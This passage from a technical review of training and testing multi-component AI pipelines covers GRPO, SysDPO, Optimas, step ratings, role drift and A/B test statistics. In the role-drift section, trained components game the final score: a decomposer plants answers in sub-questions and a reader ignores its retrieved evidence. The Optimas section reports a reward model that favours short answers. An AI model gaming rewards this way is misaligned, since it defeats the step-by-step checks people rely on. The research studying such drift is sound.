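| Prompt optimisation, then multi-module GRPO | 66.4 | 83.8 | 69.9 | 73.4 |

Combining Ziems and colleagues' method with prompt optimisation beat the original pipeline by a relative 11% (7.1 points) and prompt optimisation alone by 5% (3.4 points). They included Banking77, which has only one component, to check that their method reduced to ordinary GRPO. Without Banking77 the gains are 12% and 4%, so the multi-component tasks support the result.

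Better prompts probably help because reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes that occur. On HoVer, training raised Llama's score from 59.5 to 60.2 with the original prompts, but from 63.4 to 68.3 with optimised ones. Multi-module GRPO took an average of 18.7 hours on two processors, while prompt optimisation took 1.4 hours on one and achieved three quarters of the gain. A team should therefore optimise the prompts first, as the earlier finetuning results also suggested.

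Training produced some changes that a designer would want. The original query writer searched HoVer's articles with whole sentences. After training, it wrote strings of key terms instead. One of these, "Alex Wise Jessica Stroup Kyle Iron Fist Marvel Cinematic Universe", found all three relevant articles, while the original query had found none. The note-taker began to record which parts of a claim the search results had not confirmed, so that the next query could target them. Ziems and colleagues chose these examples by hand from cases that had improved, so the examples don't show how often such changes occurred.

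The experiment also doesn't show that grouping by component is the best choice. A variant that compared whole runs scored 75.3 on HoVer with Qwen3, against 71.0 for the main method, although the researchers also changed the loss and tuned the group sizes.

The experiments scored Banking77 and HoVer against known answers and used a language model to judge PAPILLON's replies, so they involved no human ratings. Each training run had 750 steps, and each step ran the pipeline 12 times on each of four questions, for a total of 36,000 scored outputs. At 200 ratings a day, the example service would need about six months to collect that many, and by then most of the ratings would be for outputs from outdated versions of its components.

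### SysDPO

*Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends DPO so that a choice between two final outputs trains every model that helped produce them.

The team runs the pipeline twice on the same question, stores both traces and asks which final answer is better. For each component i, let uᵢ be the log of its output's probability under the current weights divided by the probability under the original weights. Let Δᵢ be uᵢ for the preferred trace minus uᵢ for the other trace. SysDPO, their method, maximises

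log σ(β(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃)).

This is the ordinary DPO formula with a sum over components, and it follows from the product of probabilities above. The frozen search engine's probabilities don't change during training, so its term is zero.

Training pushes all three models equally strongly towards the preferred trace. If the answers differ only because the editor kept the carrier size in one of them, training still favours whichever search terms happened to come with the better answer. Only many comparisons, with different combinations of outputs, can average this out. Wang and colleagues' proof that SysDPO learns the right preferences therefore assumes that every combination of intermediate and final outputs has some chance of appearing in the data. Logs from a pipeline whose outputs vary little will fall well short of that assumption.

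Their main experiment combined a language model with an image generator. A typical request is for three pictures of a cat growing angrier. The language model writes three captions, and the generator draws a picture from each. An automatic scorer rated attributes such as brightness in every picture. The researchers used these scores to create 6,000 comparisons between sequences, preferring those in which the attribute changed in the right order and in even steps.

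| Version | Sequences in the right order |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32% |
| Only the image generator trained | 38% |
| Only the language model trained | 65% |
| Best of four attempts, no training | 67% |
| Both models trained | 73% |

Most of the benefit came from better captions, and joint training added eight points. Picking the best of four attempts did nearly as well without any training, but it requires generating four outputs and running a scorer for every request. The same scorer built the training comparisons and judged the test, so the result shows that the pair learned to produce outputs that it scores highly. The test did not measure whether people would see a cat getting angrier.

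Existing collections of preferences usually contain final answers without traces. For these, Wang and colleagues sample a few likely intermediate outputs and add up the probability of reaching the final answer through each. They tested this version with two copies of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, one of which drafted an answer for the other to refine. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the results with those of the untrained pair:

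| Training | Preferred to the untrained pair |
|---|---|
| Each model trained separately with DPO | 57.3% |
| System preferences, only the drafting model trained | 60.4% |
| System preferences, only the refining model trained | 63.9% |
| System preferences, both trained | 66.4% |

The results are in the order the theory predicts, but the test had only 193 instructions, so each figure has a margin of error of about seven points. The advantage of training both models over training only the one that writes the final answer could easily be due to chance. No person judged the pairs used for training, although Wang and colleagues describe the preferences as human-labelled.

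### Optimas

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, give each component a reward model of its own, trained to predict how its output will affect the final score. For the drafter, the procedure would be:

1. Run the pipeline as far as the drafter and sample two drafts.
2. Let the editor finish each draft several times, and average the final scores.
3. Train the drafter's reward model to prefer the draft with the higher average, using the same kind of loss as for human choices.
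4. Improve the drafter against its own reward model, without running the rest of the pipeline.
5. Keep the new drafter only if the final score rises on a small validation set.
6. Collect a few new comparisons and update the reward models, because a changed drafter alters what the other components should produce.
7. Pick another component at random and repeat.

The reward models share one language model and differ only in a small final layer. Since each component has its own target, the team can improve each one with whatever method suits it: reinforcement learning for weights, a search over wordings for prompts, or trial and error for a setting such as the number of passages. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the procedure reaches a point where no change to a single component would help, though changing two together might.

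They tested it on five pipelines. The scores measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Task | What Optimas tuned | Original pipeline | Best other method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | Weights of two models, one prompt | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | Prompts and choice of models | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | Prompts and two numerical settings | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
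| Questions needing several sources | Prompts and number of passages | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code | Prompts | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 11.9% over the best baseline. On the code task, the baseline they used scored lower than the original pipeline, and on product recommendation they appear to have divided by the original pipeline's score instead of the best competitor's. The average gain is 10.6% if each task is compared with the highest competing score, including the original pipeline's. They also turned off worked examples in the prompts of DSPy, the strongest general competitor, although Soylu and colleagues had found such examples very effective.

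Optimas trained a model's weights only in the recommendation pipeline. The test set there had 99 shopping histories, so Optimas's lead over the best competitor was about two correct recommendations. The evidence for Optimas therefore mostly concerns prompts and settings.

Given two outputs from the same component, the separate reward models picked the one that led to a higher final score 78% of the time. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, did so 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. It is evidently hard to estimate how a search query will affect an answer several steps later without having observed many outcomes.

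One of these reward models had learned to give short answers higher scores, so the optimised prompt limited answer length. The final score on that task measures word overlap with a brief reference answer, so extra words lower it. In the railway service, training on this kind of score would lead the editor to delete the carrier size.

All five pipelines used automatic final scores. Optimas used the equivalent of about 700 complete runs per pipeline, which makes it the most plausible of these methods to use with human ratings. Ordinary users couldn't supply those ratings, though, because the procedure needs scores for alternative versions of the same answer, and noisy raters would make the comparisons less reliable.

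### Having people rate the intermediate steps

A team can avoid much of the credit assignment problem by asking people to judge each component's work. Researchers call this process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, in which people judge only the final result.

Ought, the research organisation that developed the research assistant Elicit, built a workflow around the idea and described it in *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023). Developers start with a simple pipeline and run it on examples with known answers. When an answer is wrong, they open the trace, find the step that failed and improve it, often by splitting it into smaller steps. Then they run the examples again.

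One task was to report how many participants in each arm of a medical trial had kept to the treatment. The original pipeline selected one paragraph from the paper and answered from it. In 80% of its errors, it wrongly answered that the paper didn't mention the subject. The researchers read the traces and found that all 51 of these errors occurred because the selected paragraph didn't contain the answer. When they supplied the right paragraphs themselves, accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, which gave a rough estimate of what the pipeline could achieve with better selection. Their improved pipeline reached 70%.

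With human inspection, accuracy at describing a trial's placebo rose from 25% to 65%, though on only 20 test papers, and accuracy on questions about language-processing papers rose from 38% to 69%. Accuracy at detecting whether a trial used a placebo rose from 71% to 98%, but a simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" got 94%. The developers redesigned the pipeline and its prompts more than they trained models, so the gains don't show what would happen if a model learned from thousands of ratings of individual steps.

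Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues that compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer, using mathematical word problems. Feedback on each step made the reasoning more correct and easier to follow, but it required more labels.

The equation for the final score shows when those labels are worth collecting. Suppose each component's contribution has variance v, and a rater's error has variance w, whether the rater judges a whole run or one step. If the rater scores three whole runs, the noise in the drafter's average score has variance (2v + w)/3. If the rater instead scores each of the three steps of one run, the noise in the drafter's rating has variance w. Step ratings are therefore a better use of the rater's effort when w is smaller than v, that is, when raters' errors vary less than a component's contribution.

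That condition is easier to meet for a draft than for search terms, whose value depends on what the search engine does with them. Rating steps also takes time. If an annotator needs two minutes to judge a step, judging three steps in each of 200 daily runs takes 20 hours, whereas the users' 200 thumbs ratings take no annotator time. A team might reserve step ratings for a sample of failed runs, as Ought's developers did, or collect them during work that people already do. Airbnb's support employees, for example, marked relevant documents while choosing a reply.

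Language models can rate steps more cheaply. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes MAPPA, in which an AI evaluator scores every action. Lee and colleagues describe MAPoRL, which trains a verifier to score each model's answer during a debate. GPT-4o's failure in the Optimas experiment is a reason for caution, although predicting a component's effect on the final score is harder than checking whether it followed its instructions.

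### Role drift in two pipelines

Methods that learn only from the final score do not constrain how the components divide the work. SysDPO, for instance, treats two traces with the same final answer as equally good. Cao and colleagues showed in July 2026 that this can lead to role drift, in which a component stops doing its assigned job while the final score stays the same or rises.

One of the pipelines answers questions that require several facts. A decomposer with 7 billion parameters reads the question and supporting passages and splits the question into simpler ones. A solver with half a billion parameters answers these in order. The decomposer is prompted to refer to earlier answers by number instead of writing them out.

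For a question about which counties border the one containing Imperial, Texas, the decomposer should ask where Imperial is and then which counties border "#1". In one trace, it asked where Imperial was but then wrote "Pecos County, Texas" into the next two sub-questions. It had taken the name from the passages, so the solver no longer had to find it. Reinforcement learning encouraged this behavior because the weak solver often failed on abstract questions but could copy an answer included in the question.

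The other is the search pipeline described earlier, whose reader is supposed to answer from the retrieved passage. Cao and colleagues tested whether it does by altering passages. When asked whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state, the reader should answer yes if given the real passages, which place both in California, and no if an altered passage places Mount Diablo in Nevada. A reader that answers from memory will say yes both times. Training can encourage this because the search engine sometimes returns the wrong passage and the reward depends only on the answer.

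The researchers trained each pipeline with and without Role Anchor, a penalty for drift. The table gives averages over three training runs, measured at the same point near the end of training.

| | Reinforcement learning alone | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| **Decomposer and solver** | | |
| Correct final answers | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Sub-questions containing the answer | 59.6% | 14.3% |
| Correct answers with all passages removed | 5.0% | 8.0% |
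| **Search and reader** | | |
| Correct final answers | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| Correct answers after the evidence is reversed | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Correct answers with an unrelated passage | 18.7% | 3.0% |

The reader can decline to answer, so its accuracy on yes-or-no questions can be below 50%. Its prompt requires it to decline when the passage is unrelated, so the lower figure in the last row is the better one. Both decomposer pipelines nearly always failed when the passages were removed. The drifted decomposer was therefore still using the passages, but it was doing the solver's work as well as its own.

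The two components drifted at different speeds. The reader relied less on the evidence with each pass through the data. After the fourth pass, the share of the decomposer's sub-questions that contained the answer tripled in a single pass, so a team that checked only once, early in training, would have missed the change.

Cao and colleagues scored every answer automatically, so the experiments don't show how quickly human ratings would cause drift. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users have the same weakness as the automatic check, because users see only the final answer. Annotators who read the trace could reject a sub-question that gives the answer away.

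Other methods that train on final scores may cause drift too. An Optimas reward model would also learn to favour planted answers, because they lead to higher final scores. Ziems and colleagues saw only sensible changes in their examples, but they ran no test comparable to reversing the evidence.

### How Role Anchor works

Role Anchor relies on the prompt that assigns a component its job. At each position in the text, it compares the probability of the next token v under that role prompt and under a neutral prompt without the special instructions:

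u(v) = log p(v | role prompt) − log p(v | neutral prompt).

A positive u means that the role prompt makes the token more likely. Role Anchor computes this difference for the model in training and for a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. It considers the five likeliest tokens and subtracts their mean u, since adding the same amount to every token's u has no effect on what the model writes. The penalty is the average squared gap between the two sets of values, and training maximises

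average final score − λ × penalty,

where λ sets the penalty's strength.

Suppose someone asks whether cats may travel on a train. The reader's memory suggests yes, but the answer in the passage is no. Before training, the reader gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.3 under the neutral prompt, and 0.3 and 0.6 under the role prompt. The value of u is therefore −0.69 for "yes" and 0.69 for "no". If, after training, the reader gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.1 under both prompts, the role prompt no longer makes any difference and both values are zero. The penalty for these two tokens is then 0.69², or 0.48.

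Role Anchor lets the component change under both prompts as long as the role prompt keeps its original effect, whereas an ordinary KL penalty discourages any change in the output probabilities.

Role Anchor works only if the role prompt already has the right effect before training. The untrained decomposer put the answer into 13% of its sub-questions under the role prompt and 21% under the neutral one. The untrained reader followed reversed evidence 66% of the time with its role prompt and 58% without it. These differences are modest, and a poorly written prompt would leave very little to preserve. Role Anchor also lengthened training by about a fifth, and it needs trainable weights and token probabilities, which many rented models don't provide.

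### How much of the gain was drift

Compared with ordinary training, Role Anchor lowered accuracy by 6.7 points in the reader's pipeline and 25.3 points in the decomposer's. The decomposer pipeline answered 24% of questions correctly before training. Ordinary training added 31 points and training with Role Anchor added 5.7, so on average accuracy, Role Anchor removed 82% of the gain. Cao and colleagues calculate this share separately for each training run and get an average of 86%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. They conclude that most of the apparent improvement came from the decomposer doing the solver's job.

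That reading assumes that the penalty removed drift without affecting other learning. To support this assumption, the researchers identified the direction in which the weights moved while drift was growing fastest. Later updates tended to follow that direction without the penalty, but hardly did when the penalty was applied.

But successive updates to the penalised decomposer were also almost unrelated to one another. This could mean that the decomposer had little left to learn once it couldn't plant answers, as Cao and colleagues believe, or that the penalty also hindered useful learning. When they varied the penalty's strength, the decomposer pipeline's accuracy was lowest at intermediate settings and partly recovered at the strongest, so the size of the loss depends on more than the amount of drift. The 86% is best treated as an estimate for one badly matched pair of models. The reader's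 pipeline, whose two trained models were the same size, lost much less.

### Whether drift matters if accuracy rises

A user who wants to know which counties border Pecos County is better off with a pipeline that is right 55% of the time than with one that is right 30% of the time. If the decomposer can read the answer in the passages, it may be sensible to remove the solver. On this view, drift is a sign that the designer divided the work badly, and forcing the components back into their roles keeps that bad division in place.

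Cao and colleagues reply that the designer divided the problem into sub-questions so that several cheap solvers could work in parallel and a person could check the reasoning one step at a time. Both advantages disappear when the decomposer supplies the answers. A planted answer may also stop working if the team replaces the solver or the questions change, though the experiments didn't test this. A team that doesn't need parallel solvers or step-by-step checking has little reason to give up 25 points of accuracy.

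Their case is stronger for the reader. The search engine is meant to supply facts that the model doesn't know or has learned wrongly. If the railway bans cats next month, a drifted drafter will keep telling users that cats travel free, even with the new policy among its passages. Its score on old questions wouldn't reveal the error, and users who believed the answer might well approve of it. When the evidence was reversed to imitate such a change, the drifted reader answered correctly 59% of the time, compared with 87% for the anchored one.

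However, the altered passages were false, and in a real service an unexpected passage may be an error instead of an update. Users are better off if the reader ignores a claim that Mount Diablo is in Nevada. Cao and colleagues accept that whoever deploys the system has to decide whether it should rely on the passages or the model's memory. A system that answers questions about a railway's current rules should rely on the passages, provided someone keeps them up to date.

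A team can test for this kind of drift without Role Anchor or access to the weights. It can take some held-out questions, change the decisive fact in the stored passages and count how often the answer changes with it. Running the test before and after each round of training would show whether the drafter still uses what the search engine finds.

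## A/B tests of single components

An A/B test can show whether users prefer a retrained drafter's answers, provided the two versions of the pipeline differ only in the drafter. Altering stored passages can't show this, though it can show whether the drafter still uses what the search engine finds.

### Setting up the test

If the railway service wants to test adding "keep every condition and limit" to the editor's prompt, the team should first write down its metric, the share of thumbs up, and the smallest rise worth detecting. These determine how many ratings the test needs and so how long it will run. The team should also choose guardrail metrics, such as response time, that must not get worse. If it makes these choices after seeing the results, it can nearly always find a metric that happened to improve.

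GitHub A/B tests the models behind Copilot, its coding assistant. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how each test splits a new random sample of users equally between the versions for a fixed period. In one test, GitHub dropped a separate code-completion model and gave its work to another model. Users accepted fewer suggestions, so GitHub trained the remaining model further on completions. Meta and the code editor company Cursor have also A/B tested models trained from user feedback.

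The team can randomise either users or individual requests. If it randomises requests, the same person gets answers from both editors, which removes some of the differences between people from the comparison. But someone who has seen a long answer may judge a later short one more harshly, and within a conversation each version would have to build on the other's answers. Randomising users avoids both problems, so it is usually the safer choice for a chat service.

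Random assignment can still produce unequal groups by chance. In tests of a customer-support assistant, *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) randomised customers, then compared the two groups' records from before the test, including how often their chats had gone to a human operator, and found the groups similar. Another check is an A/A test, which gives both groups the same version. If differences keep appearing, something is wrong with the assignment or the logging.

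### What the result establishes

If the new editor's ratings are better by more than chance can explain, the new editor caused the difference. This conclusion applies only to the metric measured, the pipeline tested and the users who took part. A rise in thumbs up doesn't show that the answers became more accurate, since users may like answers that are confident but wrong. If the new editor has both a new prompt and a new model, the test also doesn't show which of them helped.

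The same editor might also do worse after a different drafter. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) tested 450 configurations of question-answering pipelines and found that even the size of the document collection could change which one performed best. One pipeline had the best search results with up to 15,000 documents, but another led from 25,000 onwards and was 14% ahead at 200,000. A team that doubles its search index may therefore have to repeat old tests.

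### How many ratings it takes

Miller (2010), in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of ratings in each arm:

n = 16σ² / δ²,

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ² is the variance of one rating. For a thumb, σ² = p(1 − p), with p the share of thumbs up.

The 16 comes from two requirements. To keep the risk of a false positive at 5%, the team counts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 in total. The standard error of the difference between two arms is σ√(2/n). Setting δ equal to 2.8 times this gives n = 15.7σ²/δ², and Miller rounds the 15.7 up to 16.

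With 70% approval, σ² is 0.21. To detect a rise to 73%, the service needs 16 × 0.21 / 0.03², or about 3,700 ratings per arm. At 100 ratings per arm a day, that takes 37 days.

| Rise to detect | Ratings per arm | Days at 200 ratings a day |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 71% | 33,600 | 336 |
| 70% to 73% | 3,733 | 37 |
| 70% to 75% | 1,344 | 13 |
| 70% to 80% | 336 | 3 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as long. A service of this size can detect large improvements from thumbs ratings but cannot realistically confirm a one-point gain.

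The calculation also assumes that every rating is independent, which isn't true if the same people keep coming back. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, correct for this in tests at Meta. If R holds the correlations between the results on different days, t days of data are worth only

t² / (the sum of all entries of R)

independent days. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two days, for example, two weeks of data are worth six days. Few people ask about night trains every morning, so the railway service would lose less than a social network does.

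Pairwise comparisons need far fewer responses, because the same judge chooses between two answers to the same question. If the editors are equally good, the new one should win 50% of the time. Detecting a 60% win rate with 80% power takes about 200 comparisons, and detecting 55% takes about 780.

A 60% win rate is a large difference, though. If the new editor improves three answers in 100 and leaves the rest unchanged, annotators will split evenly on the unchanged answers, and the editor will win 51.5% of the comparisons. The team would then need about 8,700 comparisons, but it can avoid most of these by showing annotators only the pairs in which the answers differ.

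### Testing several components at once

Testing a new query writer, a new drafter and a new editor one after another would take the team 112 days, while a factorial test of all three would take 37. For each user, the service randomly picks the old or new version of each component, independently of the others. This produces eight pipelines, each with an eighth of the traffic. To measure the editor's effect, the team compares all the ratings from pipelines with the new editor to all those from pipelines with the old one. The team uses the same 7,467 ratings to measure the effects of the other two components.

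*EO-Agents* (2026) applied this design, without users, to a pipeline that proposes hypotheses for research with satellite data. It assigned either GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 to each of three roles (filtering ideas, writing hypotheses and judging them) and ran all eight combinations.

The saving applies to average effects. An interaction, where the effect of one component depends on the version of another, is harder to measure. If N ratings are spread evenly over the four combinations of old and new drafter and editor, the average approval for each combination has variance 4σ²/N. The editor's average effect is the mean of the two combinations with the new editor minus the mean of the two with the old one, so its variance is also 4σ²/N. The interaction is the editor's effect with the new drafter minus its effect with the old one. This adds or subtracts each of the four averages at full weight,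 so its variance is 16σ²/N.

The standard error is therefore twice as large, and detecting an interaction as large as a main effect takes four times as many ratings. For a three-point interaction, the service would need about 30,000 ratings, or five months' worth. Interactions are often smaller than main effects. The factor of 16 in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) comes from assuming that the interaction is half as large as the main effect.

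Medical researchers have argued for decades about whether interactions between treatments undermine factorial trials. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a history of the debate, reports that many came to see a factorial trial as a way to run two trials with the patients needed for one, which works only if the treatments don't interact. Lubsen and Pocock objected that an analysis can never ignore possible interactions. The paper argues that factorial trials remain efficient even when researchers expect large interactions, as long as the analysis compares the treatments they want to know about.

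### When two improvements hurt together

Suppose the new drafter's prompt limits answers to three sentences, and the new editor's prompt asks it to remove anything the user didn't ask about. Either change alone removes padding. Together they also remove the conditions that users need, such as the carrier's maximum size. Approval might look like this:

| | Old editor | New editor |
|---|---|---|
| Old drafter | 70% | 73% |
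| New drafter | 74% | 66% |

Two separate tests against the current pipeline would show a gain of three points for the editor and four for the drafter, but releasing both would lose four points. In 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

Testing the new drafter and the new editor on the same users gives a different answer. Half the people who get the new drafter also get the new editor, so the new drafter's average approval is 70%, against 71.5% for the old drafter. The measured effect of −1.5 points doesn't apply to any combination the team could release, because the new drafter raises approval by 4 points with the old editor and lowers it by 7 with the new one. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes this problem in overlapping tests at LinkedIn and proposes estimating the tests jointly to get an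 estimate for each combination the team could launch.

The interaction in the table is 66 − 74 − 73 + 70, or −11 points. Detecting an interaction this large would take about 2,200 ratings, or 11 days. The team could also test the complete new pipeline against the complete old one before release. Detecting the four-point loss would take 2,100 ratings per arm, or three weeks.

Some evidence that real components interfere like this comes from three overlapping tests of recommendation algorithms on a video platform, where earlier researchers had found interactions. *Synthesizing Evidence* (2025) draws on these tests. For question-answering pipelines, the evidence comes from automatic scores, and *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) notes that most evaluators neither test for interactions nor report them.

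Levy and colleagues looked for interactions between components. Three changes to the search stage, tested separately, raised the score for search results by a total of 47%, but a pipeline with all three improved by only 17%. One likely reason is that two of the changes overlap, since both help to rank the right passages higher. But the combined pipeline also differed from the original in other settings, so overlap may not explain the whole shortfall. For faithfulness, which measures whether the retrieved passages support the answer, the improvement expected from the separate gains was 28%, and the best full pipeline achieved 32%. The researchers had predicted that interactions would explain at least 20% of the variation in faithfulness, but they explained less than that.

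Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested every combination of four features on 24 questions about long public documents. One feature, the completeness check, splits the question into parts, looks for each in the answer and searches again for any that are missing. Another, agentic search, breaks the question into smaller searches at the start. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

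| | No completeness check | Completeness check |
|---|---|---|
| No agentic search | 3.60 | 4.31 |
| Agentic search | 3.79 | 4.04 |

These scores are weak evidence that agentic search helps alone but hurts in combination, as in the invented example. Each score has a standard error of about 0.1, and the pattern disappears in the rest of the data. Averaged over all settings of the other two features, agentic search added 0.19 points without the completeness check and 0.05 with it. Only one of the experiment's 11 interactions was statistically distinguishable from zero, about as many as chance would produce. In both studies, components more often duplicated one another's benefits than cancelled them. The combined gain will therefore probably be smaller than the sum of the individual gains, but the combination is worth testing because a reversal is possible.

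### Errors that produce false winners

The most tempting mistake is to stop a test as soon as the result looks good. In Miller's example, a team tests two identical web pages and checks for significance at the 5% level after every visitor. If it stops at the first significant result, or after 150 visitors if there is none, it will declare a winner 26% of the time. With ten checks, each must use a 1% level to keep the overall risk of declaring a false winner at 5%. The railway team would have 37 chances to declare a false winner if it checked its dashboard every morning for 37 days.

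Stopping early also exaggerates the gain, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. After five days, with 500 ratings per arm, an observed rise must be at least 5.7 points to be significant. If the true rise is three points, every significant rise at that stage overstates it by at least 90%.

Teams that want to check results during a test can use methods that allow for it. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) defines p-values that remain valid however often someone checks them. Perini and colleagues plan daily checks from day five and set thresholds for launching or abandoning a change at each one. On about 2,000 past experiments at Meta, their rules shortened the average test from 14 days to 8 while keeping the intended error rates. These rules set the false-positive rate at 10%, and a test that never crossed a threshold would run to day 17. The guarantee also depends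 on staff following the rules, because continuing a test after the change should have been abandoned gives a useless change more chances to look good.

Testing many metrics raises the risk of a false positive, just as checking one metric many times does. With 20 independent metrics and no real effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 64%. GitHub's tests don't adjust for multiple metrics or multiple candidate models, so a single significant metric in one of them is weak evidence of a real effect.

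Novelty can distort the results of a test even when it runs to its planned end. Regular users may click on an unfamiliar feature out of curiosity, or give it a thumbs down because they miss the old one. Either reaction should fade, so the team can run the test for several weeks and compare the lift in users' first week with the lift in later weeks.

A new version can also change which users leave ratings, even though random assignment makes the users in the two arms alike. In the earlier example, an editor that encouraged satisfied users to click raised the share of thumbs up from 70% to 74.5% without satisfying any more users. Comparing the number of ratings in each arm helps to detect this. After a week, the old editor would have about 700 ratings and the new one about 820, a gap that chance would rarely produce. When the counts differ this much, annotators should judge a random sample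 of runs from both arms.

Finally, users in one arm can affect users in the other. In the customer-support tests, the same operators handled difficult cases from both groups, which kept the quality of human help equal but also connected the groups. If the new assistant solved more problems alone, the operators would have more time to help the old assistant's customers too, and the test would understate the new assistant's benefit. In the railway service, retraining the drafter on ratings from both arms would have a similar effect. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) proposes a check for companies that release a change gradually. As the new version's share of traffic grows, the results for users who stay on the old version should not change. If they do, and the time of year doesn't explain it, the arms are probably affecting each other.

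### Cheaper filters before a live test

Each A/B test takes 37 days, so the railway service can run about ten a year and has to discard weak candidates before this stage. The filter that needs the fewest resources is a fixed set of questions with automatic checks.

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, shows why one check isn't enough. Commey tested two small models on three tasks: extracting data in a strict format, answering from given sources with citations, and following instructions such as those about word counts. Commey added generic rules to the users' requests, or put a fuller set of instructions in the system prompt, and counted how many of 30 cases passed every check.

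| Task and model | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Fuller system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, Llama 3 8B | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Extraction, Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Cited answers, Llama 3 8B | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Cited answers, Qwen 2.5 7B | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Instructions, Llama 3 8B | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 | 17 | 19 |

The rules that raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 cut its score for cited answers from 26 to 9. A team that checked only extraction would have released the rules. The same rules slightly improved Llama's cited answers, so a prompt needs to be tested again when the model changes.

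Most differences of a few cases in the table could be due to chance, but the fall from 26 to 9 could not. The extraction gains are partly due to a weak original prompt, which often led the models to wrap the data in extra text. The citation check looked only for a citation marker and expected words and didn't test whether the source supported the claim. Commey wrote the prompts and the tests and ran each case once. The experiment shows that such reversals happen but doesn't estimate how often.

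Different automatic judges can also produce different winners. In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), a team entering a public evaluation of question-answering pipelines replaced the search engine in one of its designs. The new version scored highest with an automatic grader that used a marking guide, and again on new topics, but it won fewer direct comparisons than the old version. The team submitted both versions to the evaluation.

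Some companies would like to replace the users in A/B tests with language models. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), a study from Spotify, sets out when this can work. The team has to calibrate the models' responses against real people's and assume that the relationship will hold for the new version. That assumption is hardest to defend when the change is unfamiliar, which is also when avoiding a live test would save the most. Simulated users can help a team choose what to test, but the team still has to run the test with real users.

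### Choosing a model for each component

A/B tests of all 1,000 possible combinations of models would take a century. LLMSelector, the method that Chen and colleagues built for matching models to components, searches offline:

1. Start with a random assignment of models.
2. Pick one component and try every candidate model in it on a set of questions with known answers.
3. Have a language model read each trace, compare it with the correct answer and judge whether that component did its job.
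4. Keep the model with the best judgements, move to the next component and repeat until nothing changes.

Step 3 includes a judgement because the final score can mislead a search that changes one component at a time. In the table-lookup task described earlier, with GPT-4o mini as both components, replacing either one alone did not raise the final score, because the other still failed. A search that relied on final scores stopped there and never reached the perfect pairing of Claude and Gemini. A series of single-component A/B tests would get stuck in the same way. The language model could detect that Claude had found the right entry even when the final answer was wrong.

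Chen and colleagues prove that the method finds the best assignment of models to components if a model that is better for one component stays better whatever models the other components use, and never makes another component worse. These conditions rule out cases where two changes that each help alone do harm together, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real pipelines don't always meet them.

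The 70-point gain, the top of the range reported earlier, came from that lookup task, which the researchers built themselves. On four established datasets, LLMSelector beat the best single model by 5 to 11 points. These gains are still useful, and a team could run one A/B test of the winning assignment against its current pipeline.

### Interleaving two rankings

For components that rank items, interleaving is a step between offline checks and a full A/B test. The service shows each user one list merged from two rankings and records which ranking supplied the items the user chooses. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb does this.

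Suppose the current ranker orders five homes A, B, C, D, E, and the new one orders them B, C, A, F, G. For each search, a coin flip decides which ranker goes first. If the current ranker goes first, it contributes A and the new one contributes B. A and B form a pair, and a booking of either is a win for the ranker that contributed it. C is now the top remaining home for both rankers, so it is added without credit to either. The current ranker then adds D and the new one adds F, which gives A, B, C, D, F. For each user, Airbnb checks which ranker won more pairs.

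The coin flip gives both rankers the same chance of the higher place in each pair. Because every user compares both rankers directly, differences between users affect the result much less. Interleaving needed about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test. Airbnb deliberately tried a ranker that moved a random home to the top. The A/B test took weeks to reach a conclusion, while interleaving detected the harm with one day's data from a fraction of users.

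Airbnb tested 29 rankers with both interleaving and A/B tests, and the two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time. That makes interleaving accurate enough to choose candidates for an A/B test, which is how Airbnb uses it, but not to decide whether to launch.

Merging two rankers' results into one list can make a ranker look worse than it is. In one case, a new ranker was slightly less focused on booking appeal because it also served another goal. In the A/B test, users who saw only its list booked as often as before. In the merged list, its homes appeared beside more appealing ones from the current ranker, and users chose those, so the new ranker seemed to do serious harm. Airbnb's alternative is to compute both rankings, show only one, and use the hidden one to identify bookings that the two would have ranked differently. This avoids the problem, and some versions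 need even less traffic. It can still favour a ranker that makes better use of a user's recent clicks, because that ranker also benefits from clicks on the other ranker's results.

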